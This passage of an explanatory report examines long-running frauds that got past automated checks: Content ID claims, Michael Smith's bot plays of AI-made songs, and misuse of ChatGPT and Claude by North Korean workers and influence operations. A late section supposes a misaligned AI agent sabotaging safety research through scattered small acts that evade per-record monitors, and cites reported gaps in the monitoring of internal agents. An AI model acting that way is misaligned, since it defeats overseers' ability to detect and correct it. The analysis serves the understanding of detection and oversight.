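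In September 2022, after the indictment, YouTube cut the time claimants have to answer an appeal from 30 days to 7. It also let uploaders skip the first stage of a dispute when a claim blocks their video, but not when a claim only takes the advertising money. YouTube regularly reviews partners' access, but it describes the test as whether they still need to manage rights on a large scale, and a prolific fraudster would appear to meet that test. The head of another rights management firm told Billboard that YouTube had tightened access over the years and had temporarily suspended a few firms over bad claims.

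On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced a tool that finds AI imitations of singers' voices, and said it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts (Diab 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Neither measure checks who owns a recording. YouTube does not appear to have introduced a general requirement to prove ownership before registering a song.

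The weakness was still there in March 2026, when someone using the name "Murphy Rider" claimed ownership of several videos by Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that the claims came through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID. The songs were traditional and free for anyone to perform, but the recordings were Campbell's. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, suggested that somebody had noticed her recordings were missing from the recognition databases and registered them first.

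This time the claims lasted less than two weeks. They were on Campbell's own videos, so YouTube notified her directly, and she was already in the news over a separate incident involving AI-generated covers of her songs. Vydia released the claims and banned the user. LaManna defended the company by saying that only 0.02% of its more than 6 million claims had been found invalid. That would be about 1,200 claims, presumably not counting false ones that no one has reported.

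## Automated plays of AI-made songs on music services, 2017 to 2024

Teran and Batista collected royalties from real listeners' plays of other people's songs. Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, collected royalties mostly on songs he owned, using bots that played his catalogue day and night through accounts on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. To get paid, he had to get past the automated checks that music services use to tell people from bots.

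Most of the detail comes from the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Prosecutors charged Smith with three felonies. He first pleaded not guilty, but on March 19, 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count, conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On October 6 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The individual emails and sums in the indictment were never tested at trial.

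The scheme was simple in the sense used here. Smith bought the short programs that kept the music playing and then modified them, which takes some skill but no knowledge of how a service's fraud detection works. Much of the remaining work was data entry by people in the United States and abroad, whom he paid to sign up accounts under invented names. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts active.

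### How false plays cost other musicians money

A streaming service generally sets aside a percentage of its revenue for royalties and divides this pool in proportion to plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Recordings and compositions have separate pools. Recording royalties reach musicians through record companies and distributors, the firms that deliver music to the services. Songwriters' royalties go through other bodies, including the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit that the US Copyright Office designated to collect and pay out one kind of songwriting royalty.

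Suppose a service has $1 million to share out for a month in which people played songs 200 million times. Each play earns half a cent, so a musician with a million plays receives $5,000. If a fraudster adds 10 million false plays, the pool is still $1 million, so each play earns about 0.476 cents. The fraudster receives $47,619, all of which would otherwise have gone to the honest musicians. A musician with a million plays now gets $4,762, and one with a thousand plays gets $4.76 instead of $5.

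Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). In their sentencing letter, they called the losses "a drop in an ocean" (quoted in Novaknown, *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid*, 2026). The losses were probably small for most individual musicians, but that doesn't reduce the total. It also means that victims were unlikely to complain, because nobody can tell from a royalty statement that the rate should have been slightly higher.

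The services had less to lose than the musicians. If the royalty pool is a fixed percentage of revenue, false plays change who receives the money but not how much the service pays out. The services also received subscription money from Smith. Between about 2020 and 2023, he put $1.3 million of his royalties onto payment cards for the bots' subscriptions, and part of that money must have gone back into the pools.

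### The money and the sentence

Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that Smith had obtained more than $10 million. In an email that February, he had boasted of $12 million in royalties and over 4 billion plays since 2019. He eventually agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026).

The forfeited sum is the best supported of the three, since Smith accepted it. It isn't clear why it is lower than the alleged amount, but it may leave out his partners' share. In June 2019 he wrote that two associates were each receiving 10% of the proceeds, and 80% of $10.1 million is about $8.1 million. That may be a coincidence, and the two sides may have settled on an amount they could both document. The forfeited money goes first to the government, so the figure doesn't show how much musicians will get back.

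The count Smith admitted carries a maximum of five years, while each of the original three carried 20. Prosecutors asked for close to four years in prison. Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious", cited how long it had lasted, and added two years of supervised release to the prison term. Smith produced the songs with the head of an AI music company and a music promoter, whom the indictment doesn't name. Their legal status was not public when he pleaded guilty, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI*.

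### The arithmetic in Smith's email

On October 20, 2017, Smith emailed himself a breakdown of the business. He had 52 accounts with cloud-computing services, and each of them ran 20 accounts on the music services. He reckoned that each music account could play about 636 songs a day and that a play earned half a cent on average:

- 52 × 20 = 1,040 music accounts
- 1,040 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day
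- 661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day

That comes to $1,207,128 a year. These numbers are an early estimate, although Music Business Worldwide presents them as the peak of the operation. With 10,000 accounts at the same rate, Smith could have generated more than 6 million plays a day. The royalty rate he assumed was too high, since the totals in his 2024 email work out to 0.3 cents a play.

Whether 661,440 plays a day look suspicious depends on how a service counts them. The table is based on an assumed even spread of Smith's plays over 10,000 songs. He had fewer songs than that in 2017 and far more later.

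| Plays counted by | Plays a day | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Song | 66 | An obscure track with a few fans |
| Listening account | 636 | Somebody who never sleeps |
| Owner of the songs | 661,440 | A star, or a very large catalogue |

An account that plays 636 songs a day, around the clock, spends about 2 minutes 16 seconds on each. Many songs are longer than that, so the bots must have favoured short tracks or moved on before the end. A person who listened to three-minute songs for four hours a day would play 80. One busy account proves little, because a café might leave music on all day, but a thousand busy accounts that all play songs with the same owner would be very hard to explain innocently.

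Smith estimated that each bot account generated $3.18 a day in royalties, or about $95 a month, several times the price of an ordinary subscription. A service could have found such accounts by comparing what each subscriber paid with the royalties generated by that subscriber's plays. Some heavy listeners also generate more in royalties than they pay, but the gap is much smaller.

CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* notes that this should in theory be the easiest kind of streaming fraud to spot, because little-known tracks by artists who don't exist outside the services start getting a lot of plays, often from relatively few accounts. Smith used false names, different payment cards and internet connections that hid the accounts' common origin. This made the accounts harder to link by their registration details, but they still had to play his songs.

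### Why Smith needed hundreds of thousands of songs

Smith believed the services monitored individual songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to an associate in May 2019. He had learned roughly how an alert threshold worked by seeing which songs disappeared, so he set out to own more songs.

His own catalogue was far too small, so he used a music publicist's catalogue for a while and then tried selling false plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the AI music company. Under a contract from February 2019, the company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for at least 15% of their streaming revenue. The company's head wrote to him, "This is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'."

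The files arrived with strings of letters and numbers for names, so Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artists. The indictment includes alphabetical samples, with songs such as "Zygotes", "Zygotic" and "Zygotic Washstands" and artists such as Calm Knuckles and Calorie Event. The names look suspicious together, but a service that reviewed one artist at a time would have seen only an odd name.

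AI mattered here mainly because it made songs cheap to make. The songs didn't have to impress listeners, since hardly anyone would hear them. But the company's head told Smith in August 2020 that their quality was now 10 to 20 times better, and prosecutors argued that such improvements made detection less likely.

The prosecutors exaggerated how thinly Smith could spread the plays. They wrote that if he divided a billion plays among tens of thousands of songs, each song would be streamed only "a couple of times". With 50,000 songs, each would get 20,000 plays, and he would have needed 500 million songs to bring that down to two.

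The plays look sparse only when divided by both songs and days. If Smith had 400,000 songs throughout the five years, 4 billion plays would come to 10,000 per song, or five or six a day. A real but unpopular song might easily get that many.

Even so, Smith's bots played his songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music alone in April 2023, about nine times as many plays as Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received there that month, according to Justice Department figures in Stereogum's report. Novaknown labels both totals as plays from family plans, the discounted group subscriptions that Smith typically bought. If that is right, the comparison leaves out Swift's listeners on other plans. The bots' total works out to about 2.7 million plays a day, which would have required more than 4,000 accounts at the 2017 rate per account.

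### Four warnings in five years

Three organisations challenged Smith before his arrest, one of them twice. The US Department of Justice describes the exchanges in the indictment but does not name the distributors or the streaming service.

| Date | Who raised it | The concern | The response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A distributor in Manhattan | One song fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse | It warned Smith, who asked it to release the song anyway |
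| October 2018 | The same distributor | Several services had reported abuse | It said it planned to remove all his releases |
| March 2019 | A streaming service | It believed Smith had committed streaming fraud | It told another distributor, and Smith complained that it had withheld his money |
| March and April 2023 | The MLC | It suspected false plays and doubted that he could write so many songs | It halted his royalties |

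Smith denied everything each time. In March 2018 he told the distributor that he had "no intentions of committing streaming fraud", and in October he called its accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal. It isn't clear whether the distributor carried out its plan, and Novaknown found nothing in the record to show that it did. Smith used at least two other distributors over the years, so removal by one would not have stopped him.

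The dates don't quite establish Novaknown's further claim that the October warning taught Smith how to avoid the next one. He wrote on October 4 that he needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", but the indictment dates the warning only to "in or about October 2018", so he may have written this before the warning came. He could also have reached the same conclusion from the warning in March. In any case, the AI songs were already getting plays by October 18, when the promoter wrote to him, "we've proved the model works."

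The service that acted in 2019 was probably Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify* reports that at least one news outlet had identified the service from the wording of its rules, which prosecutors quoted. Smith accused the service of slander and demanded that it reinstate his music. His denial mentioned "my two albums", so the service may have found only a small part of what he was doing.

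Spotify told Music Business Worldwide that Smith had made only about $60,000 from it, or 0.6% of the alleged $10 million. Because Spotify typically accounts for about half of all streaming, the company took this as evidence that its defences worked. They probably did work for Spotify, but Smith chose where his bots played, and being caught by one service gave him a reason to use them on others. In June 2019, three months after the service acted, he reported total earnings of about $110,000 a month. Musicians were better protected in Spotify's pool but may have lost more from the other services' pools.

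The MLC may have had a clearer view than any single service, because it pays songwriters and thousands of invented artists may have led back to one songwriter. It questioned how Smith could produce so much music so quickly. His representatives replied that promotion companies had brought in the listeners, and that Smith was "the 'human' author". In its statement on the plea, the MLC said it had "identified the fraud early". The scheme was at least five years old by 2023, but the MLC could not have acted at the start because its role comes from a law passed in 2018.

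### When the payments stopped

None of these organisations could cut off all of Smith's income. The MLC controlled only one kind of songwriting royalty. The services pay recording royalties through distributors, and other collecting bodies handle the fees for publicly performing a song. The 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music took place in the month when the MLC was arguing with Smith's representatives. On March 3 that year, about two weeks before one of their denials, Smith promised a Florida distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming.

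Two of the dates are fairly well established. The service, probably Spotify, was withholding money by about March 2019, and the MLC stopped paying in March or April 2023. MLC chief executive Kris Ahrend confirmed to Rolling Stone that the MLC had withheld the royalties, according to The Washington Times (2024).

There seem to be no public dates for Amazon Music, Apple Music or YouTube Music. Novaknown reports that the streaming services kept paying until prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024. If that includes Spotify, it is hard to reconcile with the action in 2019. Prosecutors alleged that the conspiracy lasted until at least 2024, so some payments may well have continued until the arrest.

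Detection time therefore varied by operator. The service that acted in 2019 detected the scheme at most a little over two years after it began. The MLC recognised it about four years later, and it isn't known when the other services did.

### A cruder scheme in Denmark

Between 2013 and 2019, a Danish man ran a scheme similar to Smith's but made far less effort to hide it. Houghton reports in *In 1 Week, This Bot Farm Generated 5.5M Fake Streams* that his accounts played 244 tracks 5.5 million times in a single week, and that 20 accounts generated most of those plays. That is about 22,500 plays per track. Even if the 20 accounts generated only half of the total, each started a new track every 4.4 seconds on average, all week. At one point, the false plays made him the 46th highest-earning musician in Denmark.

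Both the songs and the accounts stood out, yet the scheme lasted about six years. Perhaps few services were checking in its early years. Smith's emails suggest that more were checking by December 2018, when he complained about "the anti fraud policies these guys are all using now". A scheme as concentrated as the Danish one might not have lasted long under those policies, which would explain why Smith bought so many songs.

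Danish prosecutors alleged earnings of 4.38 million kroner ($635,000), but at trial they proved only 2 million ($290,000). The court sentenced the man to 18 months in March 2024 for data fraud and copyright infringement. He had created most of the music, but 37 of the tracks were Danish folk songs with the speed and pitch changed. In February 2025 an appeal court found evidence of more extensive fraud and raised the sentence to 24 months, six months longer than Smith's, though the case involved a small fraction of the money.

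### Detection and penalties in 2025 and 2026

Spotify has since begun to fine distributors and labels for tracks with false plays. It also joined Amazon Music, SoundCloud and several distributors in an alliance called Music Fights Fraud. If the members tell one another which customers they have dropped, someone like Smith should find it harder to move from one distributor to the next. The alliance supported a prison sentence for him and told the court that fraudsters saw little legal risk.

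Apple Music has flagged 2 billion fraudulent plays and doubled its penalties, according to Hypebot's *Apple Music has flagged 2B fraudulent streams*. Townhall reports that the company gave AI's effect on fraud as one of its reasons. The number of flagged plays is hard to interpret because it rises when fraud increases or detection improves.

The French streaming service Deezer has reported that it receives 60,000 AI-made songs a day and that up to 85% of their plays are fraudulent, according to Townhall.

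The 85% is the maximum share of plays that were false, and the share of uploaders who cheat could be much smaller. If 99 people who uploaded AI songs got 100 genuine plays each and one other bought 56,100 false plays, 85% of all the plays would be false. A service that treated every AI song as suspect would be wrong about the 99 people who hadn't cheated.

If music services refused to pay for any AI-made tracks, they would not have to work out who is cheating. This policy could have removed much of Smith's income, provided that the services recognised the tracks as AI-made. It would not stop a scheme like the Danish one, which relied mostly on the man's own music.

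Estimates of the overall problem are less reliable. Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection, puts the cost to artists at about $2 billion a year. Smith took between $1 million and $2.5 million a year, depending on which total is right, so the estimate implies roughly a thousand schemes of his size. That is possible, but Beatdapp benefits from a high estimate. Detection also costs money. David Sandler of Warner Music, quoted by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, complained that fighting fraud uses money the company could otherwise spend on finding new artists.

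Hypebot argues that penalties deal only with individual offenders, and that shared royalty pools make manipulation predictable. Services could instead divide each subscriber's fee among only the musicians they play. No account could then direct more than its own fee, and paying for subscriptions to play your own songs would lose money. This would be a strong defence against Smith's method but a weaker one against someone using hijacked accounts. It would also redistribute income among honest musicians, so services can't treat it purely as a fraud control.

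### Musicians whom the checks may wrongly penalise

A service can detect that bots are playing a song without knowing who sent them. The musician may have bought the plays, or hired a promoter without knowing how the promoter worked. A rival or prankster could also have sent the bots. In May 2023 Spotify blocked some tracks made with Boomy, an AI music generator, after detecting artificial plays. Even if every detection was correct, it would not show that the track's creator was responsible.

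No major service seems to publish its false rejection rate or the number of penalties it reverses, so it is hard to say how often innocent musicians lose songs or money this way. Penalties on distributors could make the problem worse, because a distributor that has to pay for fake plays has a reason to drop a small customer instead of investigating.

Smith wrote in a 2019 letter that the service had given him no proof and no chance to defend himself, and suggested that any false plays came from promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate". He was lying, but such disputes can be difficult because a wronged musician might have written almost the same letter. In 2023 his representatives made a similar complaint to the MLC, saying that its staff had refused to document the alleged manipulation.

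Services have a good reason to withhold some evidence, since Smith used what he learned about their checks to avoid them. They could still tell an accused musician which songs and dates they are questioning. An honest musician could then look for a playlist or promotion campaign that explained the plays. These details would tell a fraudster little about the detection thresholds beyond what he could already learn from a song's removal.

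## Long-running misuse of general-purpose AI models, 2025 and 2026

A music service's bot check only has to determine whether a person was listening. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have to judge almost any kind of request, and the same request can be harmless from one user and part of a fraud from another.

Both companies publish reports on misuse they have stopped, and these reports are the main evidence on the subject. They are weaker evidence than the court records behind most of the earlier cases, because only the companies can inspect the accounts they describe, and they don't have to prove their findings to a judge.

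### Refusals, filters and account monitoring

The model itself may refuse the kinds of requests that the company has trained it to decline. Separate filters, also built with machine learning, may block the request or the answer. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that its filters examine what users type and evaluate Claude's responses, either before or after delivery. The company also monitors accounts, including who signed up, from where, and what the account has done over time. Anthropic's tools for this include Clio, which looks for patterns across large volumes of conversations.

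Account monitoring can work before a user sends a prompt. On October 22, 2024, a North Korean hacking group created four accounts with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), automated checks immediately banned two of them, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. The checks could match the group's internet addresses and domains to ones that other companies had already linked to North Korea, but they would have much less to match for a new group.

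Refusals and filters mostly work on the current conversation, and the harm may be outside it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The apps promised real people, but Claude was behind about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user.

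Many honest companies use Claude for role-play and companion apps, and the studio's instructions to the model looked much like theirs. The studio deceived users through its advertising and the in-app coins they bought to keep talking, neither of which was visible in any single exchange. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the harm came up in the model's reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but the model stayed in character. A stricter model might have refused in those few cases. Recognising the fraud required comparing thousands of personas with what the apps had promised. Anthropic does not report how long the apps had been running before April or how much their users paid.

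An account isn't always one person. Anthropic found one that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. Monitoring that treats each account as a person would mix up those customers' purposes. Someone who splits a project across ten accounts may also look like ten separate users, each doing little that raises concern.

In the biology section of the same report, Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both good and bad uses, and that doing so will require information about the account and the institution behind it. The same reasoning seems to apply to far less technical work, such as writing a cover letter.

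### North Korean workers in remote jobs

North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for the state despite sanctions. Like many of the people who rented driver accounts in Massachusetts, they do real work under someone else's name.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that such workers had used Claude to invent career histories, prepare for interviews and then do the job. About 80% of their use was consistent with already being employed. By type of task, 61% was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% general programming, 10% interview preparation and 3% server software.

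About 90% of the activity was programming help, which honest developers routinely ask for, and interview practice is hardly suspicious. The activity broke the rules only because of who was asking and why, so refusal training could not have stopped it without making the model useless to ordinary programmers.

Anthropic believes that the workers could not write code, fix errors or hold a professional conversation in English without help. Its reconstructed examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what an emoticon meant. Earlier workers had trained for years at North Korean universities, which limited how many the government could send. The evidence that newer workers are less skilled comes from their prompts, so it would mostly miss a skilled worker who rarely asked for help. Heavy use of a model also doesn't prove a lack of skill, since many competent programmers now let a model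 write most of their code.

The workers' use of Claude was simple in the sense meant here, since they only had to ask for help as any customer would. The report does call the operation "sophisticated", and the scheme as a whole has a government behind it.

Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and then found more through private exchanges of intelligence, so its own monitoring does not seem to have found the scheme first. The company gives no count beyond "a large number" and no start date, so the time to detection is unknown. Most of the activity looked like that of people who already had jobs, so some of them had probably been using Claude for a while. Afterwards Anthropic improved its tools for storing known warning signs and comparing them with activity on its platform, which is a form of linking.

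OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had already described similar accounts, used in several suspected job schemes that resembled ones OpenAI reported in February. Some users were core operators, who generated résumés in bulk and looked for people in the United States to take delivery of company laptops. Others were apparent contractors, who filled in applications and also used ChatGPT to write what looked like messages to the core operators about their pay. Résumés for many invented people, together with messages about which persona to use, are much harder to explain innocently than a single résumé.

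OpenAI was more cautious about attribution than Anthropic. It could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, and reported only that their behaviour matched schemes others had connected to North Korea.

No one has published a figure for how many jobs the workers got or kept because of Claude or ChatGPT. Employers would have to supply it, and many may not know whom they hired. OpenAI wrote that it could not independently assess whether the schemes had succeeded. Anthropic cites an FBI assessment that such work brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that amount covers the whole North Korean programme, which began before these models existed.

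### A false institute and its social media posts

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described one built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. Users in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its models, had ChatGPT write social media posts recommending the institute's articles. They told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

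Apart from that instruction, the posts resembled ordinary publicity. The strongest evidence was on the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 had been copied from other publications. The site presented an Australian professor of food science as an expert on migration. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

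OpenAI's investigators worked from the posts to the institute. The operators registered the institute's website in February 2025, and OpenAI was examining it by July 17, 2026. These dates support a detection time of at most about 17 months, but it may have been much shorter, because the report does not say when the operators began to use ChatGPT. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the users in Russia.

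### Progress reports from Latin America

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for its superiors.

A request to tidy up a progress report is unlikely to set off a filter, but these reports described the campaign. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said of the group's shortcut, "In this case it helped get them caught" (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). NPR does not explain what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts or how long the group had used them.

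The reports described a research centre that the group appeared to run through an invented person. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and that much of its output seems to have been original research by local employees. They apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and a filter checking their work would have found nothing false in it.

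The reports don't reliably show what the group achieved, because it took credit for some events it had not caused. One claim has outside support. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators wrote that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. They said the events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

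### Iranian authors who did not exist

The Iranian operation used ChatGPT more directly. It invented seven authors, pitched long articles under their names to small news outlets around the world, and got almost 100 published. NPR reports that the articles were mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. The operation apparently began before the war, since The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that it posted more once the fighting started. OpenAI thought the pattern fitted a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify the firm.

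The articles also had to get past editors, and often did. According to NBC News, which NPR cites, the Middle East Monitor in Britain published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. It has since removed their author pages. Linvill thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce such convincing English a few years earlier. But the count of almost 100 includes some easy placements. One persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff reviewing the post first.

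### An outside tip and a shared account

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude every day to prepare material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, with talking points that favoured Russia and attacked France. INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigate the Russian mercenary group Wagner, reported that Wagner had created and funded the station. Their tip started Anthropic's review, and Anthropic credits them with exposing the user.

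Claude refused the user's most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. But it helped with much routine office work, including employment contracts, job descriptions and a system for scoring staff. The contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, so even the routine documents were evidence of the station's purpose.

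LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used one Claude account to write for about 70 fake local news sites, which took whichever political side a client was paying for. Rewriting an article to a set length is ordinary work for an agency, but this account rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Links between the sites revealed the operation. They used the same hosting, and on September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

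Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the network had not yet built a real audience. But the network had probably already existed for at least four months, since the agency registered the sites in mid-2025 and the report covers activity that Anthropic stopped from December 2025 onwards. It had also published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

### How far the campaigns reached

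Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 means the content stays within one community on one platform.

| Operation | Category | Main evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|
| LKM's news sites | 2 | Little engagement beyond the network's own accounts |
| International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
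| Radio station in Bangui | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts, which local news outlets repeated |
| Russian group in Latin America | 5 | A public response from a politician |

Bot Mutiny notes that the Latin American operation is the first OpenAI has placed in Category 5. The rating is based on one politician's reaction to one school event. The scale records how far a message spread from where it started, so the rating doesn't mean that more people saw the group's material than heard the radio station. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion.

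OpenAI found that campaigns placing stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the material. In both cases the model saved the operators work, but they reached their audience through broadcasters or publishers that already had one.

### What the companies don't report

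Like the court records, the reports describe only operations that somebody caught. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The reports can't show how common such misuse is, and nobody outside the companies can estimate how many operations went undetected. The finding that most influence operations attract little attention may not hold for undetected operations.

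Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is only as reassuring as its monitoring is reliable, and the company does not publish how often that monitoring misses malicious activity.

Most of the cases also lack a time to detection. One of the few durations either company gives is nine months, for a Chinese group that used Claude against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam. Anthropic found the group through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning investigators went looking instead of responding to a routine alert. The group was technically skilled, so the case does not count as simple, but it does show that a serious attacker could remain a customer for most of a year.

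The reports contain almost no information about honest users. A public relations firm generating dozens of similar posts, a translator polishing political articles or an applicant rehearsing for interviews could resemble one of these operations. The companies' case studies include neither the number of accounts that monitoring flagged nor the share of bans that were mistakes. False acceptances are even harder to count, because there are no confirmed outcomes for the accounts that the companies left alone.

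Each company also has only part of the evidence. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several companies' models (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025, which has the same title as the June report). AI companies depend on journalists, researchers and social networks to learn what happens to output after it leaves their platforms.

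A ban may not end the misuse. A marketing company in the Philippines had ChatGPT write thousands of short comments supporting President Marcos. OpenAI banned the company's accounts and believed it then tried several times to return. OpenAI did not report whether any attempt succeeded for long, and it would know only about the attempts it recognised.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also reporting on themselves. They choose the cases, judge their own response and rate the damage, and both gain from looking vigilant. The reports are still useful because both companies voluntarily admit that they learned of some operations from outsiders, and both publish details, such as website addresses, that others can check. Independent evidence supports parts of the reports on the Bangui, Peruvian and Middle East Monitor cases, but it does not cover how well the companies' monitoring works.

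### When the user is an AI agent

A company may need to watch its own AI agents as well as its human users. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and AI companies increasingly rely on them for internal work, including safety research and training new models. The companies worry that a misaligned agent, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use the access this work gives it to cause harm, for example by spoiling research into its own risks. Other AI models therefore review records of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity for staff to judge.

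Such a monitor has the same difficulty as a filter that judges one conversation at a time. If an agent skips a test on Monday and loosens a setting on Thursday, each record looks like a shortcut or an honest mistake, both of which are common among agents. A reviewer could detect a purpose only by comparing the two records, or by finding that other copies of the same model kept making errors in the same direction.

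In some ways the company is better placed than it is with outside customers, because it can keep every record, knows which model did the work, and can rerun the task to see whether the behaviour recurs. However, an agent working on the company's own software may come across information about how the monitoring works, which an ordinary customer would never receive.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents could have let an agent escape observation. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation of its most capable models and every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

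## Why monitoring missed these schemes for so long

The tables below compare six of the cases. The first gives the size of each scheme, and the second compares what the automated check tested with what the operator needed to know.

| Case | Duration | Number of acts | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices in Shanghai | 2018 to January 2021 at the latest | Not published | 500 million yuan (about $76 million), face value of the invoices |
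| Unemployment claims in California | October 2020 to December 2021 | At least 180 claims | At least $3.4 million, actual loss (over $7.5 million sought) |
| Driver accounts in Massachusetts | January 2019 or earlier to at least April 2021 | Accounts in the names of over 2,000 people | Over $791,000, gross receipts of one member |
| False claims in Content ID | May 2017 to late 2021 | Over 50,000 songs | About $23.4 million, royalties received |
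| Automated plays on music services | 2017 to 2024 | Over 4 billion plays, by Smith's own count | About $8.1 million, forfeited (over $10 million alleged) |
| North Korean workers' use of Claude | Start unknown, reported August 2025 | Not published | Not published |

| Case | Question the check answered | Question that mattered | Earliest available signal | Who exposed the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
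| Shanghai | Does the video show the right face, moving? | Is that person in front of this phone? | Not public | Investigators of a false-invoice case |
| California | Does the selfie match the licence? | Is this the person named in the claim? | The same face on a second claim | ID.me's own investigators |
| Massachusetts | Does the photo match the licence, and is the named person's record clean? | Is that record the driver's own? | April 2019: a phone bearing one woman's name opened an account in another's | Uber's investigators, by Uber's account |
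| Content ID | Does this video contain the registered recording? | Does the claimant own it? | May 2017: complaints from YouTube users | Users and another rights firm complained, and tax investigators ended it |
| Music services | Does this song have a suspicious number of plays? | Is anybody listening? | By October 2017: accounts that played music around the clock | A distributor, a streaming service and the MLC, separately |
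| Claude | Is this request harmful? | Who is asking, and what for? | Not public | Outside reports, then Anthropic |

The sums count different kinds of money, so they can't be used to rank the schemes by harm. "Missed" describes only some of the cases, because in the California, Massachusetts, Content ID and streaming cases, somebody noticed at least part of the abuse within roughly a year of its known start. An explanation has to cover why the checks kept accepting the abuse and why it continued after the first signs.

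### One act at a time

Slow exploitation consists of many small acts, so checking each act separately reveals little. This is much of the reason monitoring missed four of the schemes. ID.me did not compare applicants' selfies with each other when Jaklitsch began. A delivery company approved ten accounts that showed only two faces. Smith kept the number of plays per song low. A North Korean worker's request for help with a website looks like any other programmer's.

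Checking items one at a time explains less in the other two cases. In Shanghai, each application was faulty on its own, because the platform accepted a recording in place of a camera feed, so a better check of individual applications would have stopped the group. AdRev, the intermediary that registered MediaMuv's stolen songs, did consider the catalogue as a whole, but was reassured when it compared the number of known errors with the number of songs.

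Even in California, some of the claims looked odd on their own. According to the Sacramento Bee, Jaklitsch filed one as a "children's zoo caretaker" who had earned $124,000 and another as an aqua fitness instructor who had earned $105,000. A reader might well have questioned either claim, but the programme let applicants certify their own earnings, so staff had little reason to look.

### Accurate answers to a narrower question

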